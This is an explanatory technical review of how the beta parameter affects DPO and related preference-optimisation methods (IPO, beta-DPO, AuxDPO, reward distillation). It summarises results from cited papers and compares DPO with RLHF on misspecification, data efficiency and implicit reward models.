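DPO usually improves a model at the common default of β = 0.1. The best value is often lower, but a value only slightly below the best can leave the model worse than before training. The best value depends on the data, the reference model and the learning rate. Length-normalised DPO needs values around 50 times larger.

### What changes with beta

Suppose 75% of judges prefer response A to response B. DPO represents this preference with a margin of log 3, about 1.1, where the margin is beta times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. That difference must therefore reach about 1.1 nats at β = 1, 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. This means training has to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by 3 at β = 1, by about 59,000 at β = 0.1 and by about 5 × 10^47 at β = 0.01.

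Real training may stop long before it reaches these targets. How far it gets depends partly on each pair's gradient weight, σ(−margin), which shrinks as the margin grows. The weight falls to 0.05 when the log-ratios differ by 2.9 nats at β = 1, by 29 nats at β = 0.1 and by 294 nats at β = 0.01.

If beta is too large, pairs lose their influence before the model has changed much. For a 300-token response, a shift of 0.01 nats per token is enough to reach 2.9 nats, and a reader would hardly notice it. If beta is very small, the weights can stay near 0.5 for the whole run, and the learning rate and number of training steps determine how far the model moves. In the limit of zero, the weights never fall, and DPO becomes the unweighted objective that made Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation model repeat the word "when".

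Some papers describe the opposite effect of beta. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) says that small values weaken the preference signal and large values make updates too aggressive. This is true of the first steps of plain gradient descent, because DPO's gradient includes beta as a multiplier. But optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of beta's effect on the size of the update.

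Because beta and the learning rate interact, tuning one while holding the other fixed can miss the best combination. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) therefore searched four learning rates together with three values of beta when training on maths problems.

### Five values on two models

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two SFT models on UltraFeedback with five values of beta. The models were Tulu 2 7B and the Mistral 7B model from which Zephyr was trained. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. The last column of the table gives the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward.

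| Beta | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2 7B, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate output | 75.0% |

Both models scored best with beta well below the default. For Tulu 2, halving beta from its best value brought the score below where it had started, and halving it again broke the model. A developer who tracked only the last column would not have noticed the failure, because the broken model ranked pairs nearly as well as the best one.

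The damage was concentrated in a few tokens. Among frequent tokens in the Mistral models, the end-of-response token lost the most probability. It lost more at lower values of β, so the models wrote longer answers. At β = 0.01, the average answer was about 75% longer than before DPO. Liu, Liu and Cohan point out that the KL penalty applies to whole responses and doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens. A token whose log-probability falls by 10 becomes about 22,000 times less likely.

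The best beta also depends on the reference model, which need not be the model that training starts from. When Liu, Liu and Cohan used the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference for their Mistral model, the best beta they tried was 1.0, and the score rose to 20.3. A large beta keeps the policy close to the reference, which helps when the reference is the better model. Much of the gain may have come from imitating the reference model, which itself scores 20.6.

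A stronger reference model didn't always help. With the same reference, Tulu 2 never beat its starting score, and its output was degenerate at β = 0.1 and below. With Llama 3 70B as the reference, Tulu 2 reached 11.2, again at β = 1.0. Liu, Liu and Cohan suspect that the reference model has to be similar to the model being trained, for example by sharing its base model or family.

### Over-optimisation

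A model is over-optimised when moving further from the reference model makes its output worse, even though the training objective keeps improving. Researchers first studied this in RLHF, where the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in DPO. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

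The win rate first rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well:

win rate ≈ d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and beyond that point lowering beta reduces quality.

With a low beta, the win rate usually peaked within the first quarter of an epoch, then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. Stopping early can therefore partly substitute for a larger beta. A developer who saves only the final model might blame the low beta when the run was too long.

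Larger models were less prone to over-optimisation. At the same values of beta, the 1B model moved much further from its reference model than the 6.9B model did, and began to deteriorate almost at once. Additional runs with Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF showed a similar pattern. These models are all small by current standards, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether the trend continues.

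They also found that neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards had much relation to the win rate, which agrees with the Tulu 2 results. Developers therefore can't rely on either metric to choose beta. They have to generate responses from each candidate model and have them judged, which is expensive.

One proposed cause is that a small beta amplifies the model's errors about text that the training data don't contain. In a token-by-token analysis of DPO, the value of an unfinished response is an average over all its possible continuations that favours the better ones. The smaller beta is, the closer this average comes to the value of the single best continuation, so a continuation that the model overrates has more effect on it. For example, two equally likely continuations with rewards of 0 and 1 have a combined value of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1.

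A large beta also has a drawback. When the penalty was tighter, response length explained more of the variation in the implicit rewards, most strongly in the smallest model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses.

### When every label is certain

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024; first published in 2023) makes a more fundamental criticism. If every judge prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing that difference by any beta still gives infinity, so DPO's optimal policy never generates B and the KL penalty has no effect on the final odds.

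A preference always looks unanimous when a pair has only one label. Even with three labels per pair, an 80% preference for the better response looks unanimous 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies for 18,000 steps in a small test with three possible responses and one label per comparison. The DPO policy ended up giving nearly all the probability to the top response at every value of beta they tried.

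This describes what happens if training continues indefinitely, but language models are usually trained on each pair only once or a few times. The margin also grows more and more slowly. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, raising the margin from 0 to 10 takes over 100 times as many steps as raising it from 0 to 5. Beta therefore still has an effect in practice. In the experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, the KL divergence at the end of training clearly depended on beta. But the same beta can produce very different models after one pass over the data than after three.

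### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to restore the effect of the KL penalty. IPO replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that the policy's response beats a randomly drawn alternative, and still subtracts beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. Unlike the Bradley–Terry reward, which can be infinite, this probability can't exceed 1. At the optimum, the odds of one response against another can therefore grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the reference model.

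The loss for each pair is a squared error:

IPO loss = [log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected) − 1/(2β)]²

At β = 0.1, training moves the difference between the log-ratios toward 5 nats and stops there. If a pair's labels disagree, the target is the average of their individual targets, each of which is +5 or −5. The table compares the resulting differences, in nats, for an isolated pair at β = 0.1.

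| Judges who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

IPO moves the policy less than DPO in every row, so the same beta doesn't have the same strength in both methods. Because IPO's target is finite, its loss shrinks the gap between two responses if that gap exceeds the target, even when the preference is overwhelming. The target can also be too small to correct a wrong ranking in the reference model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues showed that IPO reverses such a ranking only if 1/(2β) exceeds the rejected response's lead. For a lead of 20 nats, beta has to be below 0.025.

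IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement either, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on one preference in an artificial task, both DPO and IPO moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### How IPO has fared

The paper that introduced IPO tested it only on toy problems with three or four options. In later tests with language models, IPO performed well but did not consistently beat DPO. In the Reddit experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same beta and was less prone to over-optimisation, with little or none in the 6.9B model. IPO's smaller targets explain some of the difference in KL divergence, but the milder decline in quality is a real advantage.

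*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough comparison of DPO and IPO, with equal tuning for both. It tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each of eight methods, then compared the best version of each. On Reddit summaries with a 3B model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the reference summary 91.2% of the time and IPO's 91.4%. On Arena-Hard, with Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored 19.0 and IPO 19.1. IPO had the best length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of all eight methods with Mistral 7B, but not with the other models.

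IPO still needs tuning. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024), which applied three preference losses to models that match images with text, found IPO particularly sensitive to beta. There is little guidance on what value to use. In an October 2026 comparison, *GAW-PO* (2026) set IPO's parameter to 0.1 because it used that value for DPO, noting that the original IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. According to the table above, this choice limits IPO to much smaller changes than DPO.

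According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising the IPO loss on newly generated pairs is equivalent to using self-play to find a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats.

### Does the best beta depend on the pairs?

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that no single beta suits a whole dataset. They trained Pythia-1.4B on the original HH-RLHF pairs, whose two responses are often similar in quality, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered this win rate from 42% to 33%. On a second dataset they built with a larger quality gap between the paired responses, a higher beta tended to improve the results.

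They argue that similar pairs are informative and justify large updates, while pairs with an obvious winner lead to overfitting. The theory partly supports this. At any beta, a clear preference calls for a larger change than a slight one, so limiting the change requires a larger beta for clear preferences.

But the experiment changed more than the size of the gap. To make the large-gap pairs, Wu, Xie and colleagues kept the chosen responses and replaced every rejected response with one from a Pythia-2.8B model. Since that model wrote all the rejected responses and none of the chosen ones, the trained model could separate them by style, and a low beta lets training exploit this difference more. Label noise may also have contributed. The original pairs contain many wrong labels, which weaken the preferences that DPO learns, and a lower beta partly makes up for this. The large-gap pairs should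 have fewer wrong labels, because few of the Pythia responses can have been better than the chosen ones.

β-DPO adjusts beta for each batch of training pairs:

β = β₀ × [1 + α × (average margin in the batch − M₀)]

Here β₀ is the base value (usually 0.1), α is a number between 0 and 1, and M₀ is a running average of the margins in earlier batches. Batches that the model already separates well get a larger beta. The method also drops 20% of the pairs in each batch at random, with a higher chance of dropping those whose margins are unusually high or low. A very low margin may indicate a wrong label, and a very high one suggests the model would learn little more from the pair.

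The table gives win rates on HH-RLHF for three sizes of Pythia.

| Training | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| DPO with adjusted beta | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| β-DPO, with adjusted beta and filtering | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

For the two smaller models, adjusting beta added less than one percentage point, and most of the gain appeared only with filtering. This isn't surprising, because averaging over a batch removes most of the variation between pairs. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1, the average margin of 64 pairs typically differs from the running average by about 0.13. Beta then changes by at most 13% for a typical batch, compared with the fivefold change in the experiment that motivated the method.

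Setting beta separately for each pair lowered DPO's win rate, although it would allow larger adjustments. On a dataset with 40% large-gap pairs, DPO's win rate was 29.2%. It fell to 16.8% with a separate beta for each pair and rose to 34.9% with one for each batch. Wu, Xie and colleagues found that the pairwise rule exaggerated the influence of outliers.

β-DPO also helped larger models. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 40.4 to 43.4 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 21.0 to 23.6 for Mistral 7B Instruct, although Mistral's uncorrected score fell slightly. But the method doesn't relieve developers of choosing a value. Because M₀ follows the average margin, beta stays close to β₀ over the course of training, and a poor β₀ remains poor.

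*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which also lets the base value of beta change. The method estimates how the policy would treat each pair if beta were slightly smaller or larger, and adjusts that pair's beta accordingly. The average of the adjusted betas over the batch becomes the base value for the next step, so beta can drift far from its starting value.

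The estimate needs no extra training run, thanks to the formula for DPO's ideal policy. Dividing beta by a number k raises the factor e^(r/β) to the power k. The ideal policy for the new beta is therefore

π₀(A) × (π(A)/π₀(A))^k, rescaled to sum to 1

where π is the ideal policy for the old beta. During training, the current policy stands in for π. The method applies the formula to one token at a time, which makes the rescaling easy to compute. The result is only an approximation, since the current policy may be far from ideal.

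### Why length-normalised DPO uses larger values

Published values of beta range from 0.01 to 10, mostly because different losses measure different quantities. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so beta has to be larger to produce a similar margin. For two responses of equal length,

equivalent beta in ordinary DPO = beta in length-normalised DPO / number of tokens

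A length-normalised β of 5 therefore corresponds to an ordinary β of 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens, 0.02 for 250 tokens and 0.01 for 500 tokens. For typical chat answers, this is the range in which Liu, Liu and Cohan got their best results. For reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens, it corresponds to 0.001, which would probably be far too low in ordinary DPO. Normalisation keeps the change per token moderate even for these traces, because a 75–25 preference at β = 5 requires the average log-ratios per token to differ by only 0.22 nats, whatever the length.

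Olmo 3 uses length-normalised DPO. Blank and colleagues kept its training setup for their sycophancy experiments and list a beta of 5, a learning rate of 1e-6 and one epoch. SimPO also averages over tokens, but it has no reference model to keep the policy close to, so its beta only scales the margin.

Three other recent papers list the beta values used or searched: *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025), *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) and *GAW-PO*.

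| Source | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* | 0.01 to 0.1 | 2 to 2.5 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 3 |
| *GAW-PO* | 0.1 | 10 |
| Blank and colleagues | 5, length-normalised | 2 |

A published hyperparameter value may not transfer to a new setup, even within the same method. The model in *GAW-PO* didn't learn with SimPO's recommended learning rate, and training worked only after the rate was doubled.

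### How much tuning DPO needs

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO in 2023 as a method that needs little tuning. That claim has held up fairly well if the goal is just some improvement. In the experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan, the default beta of 0.1 improved both Mistral and Tulu 2. Mistral got about three quarters of the best available gain, but Tulu 2 got less than half.

Performance on some tasks is also less sensitive to beta. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* found only modest differences between values of beta when a small model learned to say whether two sentences meant the same thing. The responses were single labels, so the model could make few kinds of errors.

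For open-ended writing, the values of beta that work best are also the riskiest. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that lower values gave DPO higher scores but made them vary more between runs. Length-normalised DPO and SimPO varied less, which is partly why the paper recommends SimPO as a starting point. A developer who can do only one run is safer with a beta of 0.1 than 0.01, because a value that is too high only limits the improvement, while one that is too low can ruin the model.

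The choice of beta can change how DPO ranks against other methods. Zephyr, trained with DPO at β = 0.1, scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2, below the 14.7 of ORPO, a rival method without a reference model. In a comparable setting, DPO at β = 0.01 scored 16.3. Rival methods can also benefit from tuning beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta to ORPO and a related method, ASFT, which both originally lacked one. Tuning it raised win rates on Reddit summaries by 7 percentage points for ORPO and 43 for ASFT. After equal tuning, several reported improvements over DPO disappeared, so a gain of a few points over DPO at a single default beta is weak evidence for a new method.

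## Would RLHF avoid these failures?

RLHF would avoid some of these failures. Its reward model learns from the same preference pairs through the same Bradley–Terry formula, so wrong labels, length bias and contradictory majority preferences distort it too. But RLHF trains a separate reward model, while DPO has to represent the reward through the language model's own probabilities. This puts DPO at a disadvantage when those probabilities can't represent the true reward, and often when it has to judge unfamiliar text. However, RLHF depends heavily on its reward model, and its reinforcement learning stage is harder to run.

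### When the policy can't express the reward

DPO's derivation lets every probability take any value, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so changing one probability also changes others. Gopalan and colleagues worked out what DPO does in that case, assuming unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Of all the rewards the policy can express, DPO picks the one that minimises

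sum over pairs of [number of comparisons × KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted preference probability)]

If the policy can express the true reward, this sum can reach zero, and it doesn't matter how often each pair occurs. Otherwise, DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the most common pairs count most.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the opposite.

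With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, apart from a shared constant. Each comparison calls for a different θ:

- A beats C by 1 point, which requires θ = 1.
- B beats A by 1 point, which requires θ = −0.5.
- B beats C by 2 points, which requires θ = −2.

B is the best response, so θ should fall, but DPO raises θ if most of the comparisons are between A and C. The last row of the table is the exact maximum of the RLHF objective at β = 1. The other rows are results from Gopalan and colleagues, who propose AuxDPO as a remedy.

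| Method | Comparisons: A–B, B–C, A–C | θ | Probability of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 21% | 0.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | 5, 5, 50 | −0.50 | 51% | 1.20 |
| Ideal RLHF | any mix | −1.00 | 67% | 1.42 |

θ rises as the A–C comparisons become more dominant, and at θ = 0.5 the average reward has fallen to 0.88. If the A–B comparisons dominate instead, θ approaches −0.5 and training succeeds. IPO and DPO-Positive also lowered the average reward on the lopsided dataset, but only to 0.97.

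A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn the right rewards from any of these datasets. Reinforcement learning would then lower θ, because that raises the average reward. If the reward model is accurate and the optimiser finds the maximum, RLHF can never end up with a lower average reward than it started with. The starting policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that does better on the RLHF objective must also have a higher average reward.

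The reference model gives every response a probability of one third, so poor coverage can't explain DPO's failure here. But the lopsided dataset does break another of DPO's conditions, that the pairs come from the reference model. If they had, the three comparisons would be equally common, and DPO would raise the average reward to 1.17. That is still well short of 1.42, so limited capacity lowers the reward even with balanced pairs. The policy ends up worse than before training only when the data is also lopsided.

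A smaller β makes the error more extreme. DPO keeps the product of β and θ constant for a given dataset, so at β = 0.1 the same lopsided dataset gives θ = 4. The policy then outputs A 98% of the time and B about 0.03% of the time. Its average reward is 0.98, while ideal RLHF would get almost 2.

It is uncertain how much this matters for large language models. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite problem, that policies overfit because they have billions of parameters and far fewer preference pairs. The same model can have both problems, since it may fit every training pair and still be unable to adjust the probabilities of all other responses independently. Overfitting is the main concern when data are scarce, while Gopalan and colleagues describe an error that remains however much data there is.

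### How AuxDPO works

When a policy has limited capacity, many different rewards lead RLHF to nearly the same policy. In the example, θ only trades A against B, so if beta is large, adding 5 points to the rewards of both A and B barely changes the RLHF solution. It would change DPO's solution, because DPO also fits the comparisons with C.

AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset an extra number, δ, which the developer discards after training:

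AuxDPO loss = −log σ(margin + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)) + penalty

The penalty is meant to restrict these numbers to changes in reward that wouldn't affect the RLHF solution. In the example, this allows them to raise or lower the rewards of A and B by the same amount. At θ = −0.5, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding 1.5 to A and B gives exactly 1, 2 and 0. The extra numbers account for the comparisons with C, so θ only has to fit the comparison between A and B.

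The theory behind AuxDPO assumes a large β. At β = 1, AuxDPO's θ of −0.5 is half of RLHF's −1.0. At β = 10, the two values are nearly equal, at −0.050 and −0.053. Typical DPO training uses β = 0.1 or less, far outside the range the theory covers.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions on subjects such as law and chemistry. They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback's general preference pairs and the other on pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions that were not in the test.

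| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

They also tested how well three models ranked chosen above rejected responses. AuxDPO did best in eleven of twelve comparisons, and IPO beat it in the other. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits the theory, since a model with fewer trainable parameters is more limited.

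These gains are large, but they don't show that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF solution in a language model, because the language model tests include no RLHF baseline and don't report beta. The penalty also works differently at this scale. It is zero when the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, each multiplied by its δ, add up to zero. With billions of parameters and far fewer responses, the gradients are probably linearly independent, in which case the sum is zero only if every δ is zero. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues apply the penalty one batch at a time and add a term that keeps the δ values away from zero. The improvement may therefore come from something other than the mechanism in the theory. AuxDPO also needs more memory, about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

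### Which model is the weaker one?

The example gives RLHF a perfect reward model and DPO a limited policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods under every combination of adequate and inadequate reward models and policies, with unlimited data from the reference model. The table shows the pattern for the A, B, C example. A flexible model can treat each response separately. The one-parameter policy is the one described above, and the one-parameter reward model can only give scores of x, −x and 0. The figures are average rewards at β = 1 with balanced comparisons.

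| | Flexible reward model | One-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible policy | RLHF 1.58, DPO 1.58 | RLHF 1.17, DPO 1.58 |
| One-parameter policy | RLHF 1.42, DPO 1.17 | RLHF 1.17, DPO 1.17 |

RLHF does better than DPO when only the policy is limited, and online DPO may not help at all in that case. DPO does better when only the reward model is limited. If the policy and reward model have the same limitation, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, although Shi and colleagues showed that online DPO can then beat both. If the policy and reward model are limited in different ways, either RLHF or DPO can do better.

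*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) finds that misspecification hurts RLHF more than DPO when the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward. In that case, RLHF keeps a constant error no matter how many pairs it has, while DPO can shrink the error by using a smaller beta as the dataset grows. This is compatible with the finding of Gopalan and colleagues, who limit the policy rather than the reward model.

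Shi and colleagues argue that in language models, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the limited one. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy writes one token at a time, so it has to learn how promising every unfinished response is. That depends on both the reward and how the reference model might continue the response. This may be why small reward models often work well. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. According to Shi and colleagues, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) similarly proposed that RLHF has an advantage because learning the reward first narrows the search for a policy when the reward is simpler than the best policy.

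Shi and colleagues tested the theory by training GPT-2-large to give harmless answers, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO won when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also won when both were weak, which they attributed to a particularly weak reward model. In the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward, which developers don't have in practice.

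### How many pairs each method needs

Data are limited in practice, and in theory neither method is always better in that case either. For simple linear models, Nika and colleagues showed that the shortfall from the best possible reward includes a term proportional to √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where n is the number of pairs and d_R and d_P are the numbers of parameters in the reward model and the policy. With 100 parameters in each and β = 0.1, these expressions give the following values.

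| Pairs | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The table leaves out constants and the reward lost by staying close to the reference model, so only the trend is meaningful. RLHF does better with few preference pairs and DPO with many. Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have more parameters than training pairs, which favours RLHF. DPO can't avoid the penalty for moving away from the reference model just by using a tiny beta, because its error grows as beta falls. At its best beta, DPO's error shrinks with more data at the same rate as RLHF's.

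Shi and colleagues found a further advantage for RLHF when the reward depends on only k out of d features. A sparse estimator can then learn the reward from n preference pairs with a squared error of about (k log d)/n. DPO can't benefit in the same way, because the value of an unfinished response may depend on all d features, so its error is about d/n. They cite work in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features and 5% of them in use, DPO would need about 2.4 times as many pairs as reward learning to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

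This proof covers only two-token responses, and the estimator that achieves the low error isn't computationally efficient. For a practical estimator, Shi and colleagues proved only that the error is at most about √((k log d)/n). Their lower bound on DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d², where the practical estimator's bound is no smaller than DPO's error. Ordinary reward models also aren't trained to find sparse solutions.

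Their experiment is more direct evidence. They trained GPT-2-large both as an ordinary reward model and with DPO, using the same 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety or overall quality. The reward model made better use of small datasets for both kinds of preference.

### Judging unfamiliar text

A trained DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward ranks responses. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward model with explicit ones based on the same language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

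Lin and colleagues found that an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%. They then tested changes in prompts and responses separately. They changed the prompts by training on Reddit summaries and testing on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B models write new responses. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

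This matters in practice if developers use the implicit reward to label new responses for iterative DPO. Lin and colleagues compared these labels with those from an explicit reward model, using Gemma-2B, which scored 10.1 on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised the score to 13.9 with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1 with the implicit reward.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) traced the gap between explicit and implicit reward models to how each computes its score. An explicit reward model applies one extra layer to the hidden vector that represents the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. An implicit reward model adds up the log-ratios of the response's individual tokens, so its score depends much more on the exact wording.

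In their clearest test, they trained small models to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Their analysis suggests why the result can be worse than chance. Training makes the four chosen phrases more likely where the model is about to express agreement, which leaves less probability for other ways to agree. It also makes the four rejected phrases less likely where the model is about to express disagreement, leaving more probability for other ways to disagree. The implicit reward can therefore fall for an agreeing paraphrase and rise for a disagreeing one.

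That is a serious fault in a model used to judge responses, but it need not harm the text that the policy generates. If probability moves from one way of agreeing to another, the policy still agrees. The harm depends on where the probability goes, as with likelihood displacement.

Larger tests gave more mixed results. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones on held-out pairs and on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On maths and code, the implicit rewards did as well or better. They therefore struggle more with new wording than with new subjects.

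Researchers had also suggested that the implicit reward is less accurate because DPO has to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit reward can be accurate without the policy learning to write good responses. A policy can score every correct response at least m points above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by at most a factor of e^(m/β). With m = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so a total probability that starts at one in a trillion can stay below one in 40 million.

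DPO can teach a model to recognise good answers without teaching it to produce them. In one experiment, the task was to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. DPO's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, yet the policy never produced a correct route.

### Using a reward model without reinforcement learning

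Fisch and colleagues combined the two approaches through reward-model distillation. They first train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs, then train the policy to match its scores:

distillation loss = [r(A) − r(B) − (implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B)]²

If the reward model scores response A 1.5 points above response B and β = 0.1, their log-ratios should differ by 15 nats. This target is finite even if each pair has only one label, so the loss doesn't push the policy toward infinite margins. IPO is the special case in which the chosen response leads by the same amount in every pair. The reward model can score all the responses before the policy's training begins, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text.

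Fisch and colleagues proved that distilling the true reward gives the same policy as RLHF if the pairs cover all possible responses and the policy can take any form. Distillation alone doesn't solve misspecification. In the A, B, C example with 5, 5 and 50 comparisons, distilling the true rewards gives θ = 0.40, the same as DPO. With equal numbers of each pair, it gives θ = −0.5, like AuxDPO. But distillation needs no labels for its pairs, so a developer can easily generate more pairs from the reference model to correct the imbalance.

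The reward model may still be wrong. Fisch and colleagues therefore also propose a pessimistic version, which uses several plausible reward models and trains the policy to improve on the reference model even under the least favourable one. In practice, this adds a penalty for giving low probability to responses that the reference model would often generate.

"Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation" compared distillation with DPO and IPO on Reddit summaries, using one reward model as both the judge and the true reward. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across sets. Distillation, particularly the pessimistic version, did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased, and about as well when they were not.

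One version used five reward models, each trained on data with a different preference for length. That works only if the developer already suspects length bias. All five models could still share a bias nobody had thought of.

### RLHF's own failures

A better reward model doesn't make RLHF safe, because the policy can still exploit its errors. Lin and colleagues point out that the gap between the learned reward and the true one can grow as training continues. Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models also lost accuracy on reworded chat responses, though less than implicit rewards did.

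DPO can over-optimise as well, but a separate reward model gives developers more ways to prevent it. According to Fisch and colleagues, developers can regularise the reward model, reshape its scores or average several reward models, and such changes are harder to make in DPO.

RLHF also costs more and has more settings to tune. Gopalan and colleagues list beta, the learning rates and the limits on each PPO update, and add that developers have to control response length and prevent reward exploitation. Poor settings can cancel RLHF's advantage, as they did at first in Xu and colleagues' programming tests.

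DPO and PPO have each won some direct comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PPO beat DPO once it was well tuned. Shi and colleagues also cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), in which RLHF with a good reward model beat DPO on Tulu 2 models.

Shi and colleagues cite contrary evidence from the original 2023 experiments, in which DPO beat PPO. They attribute that result to a weak reward model, but DPO won the film-review test even when PPO had the true reward, so PPO must have failed to make full use of that reward.

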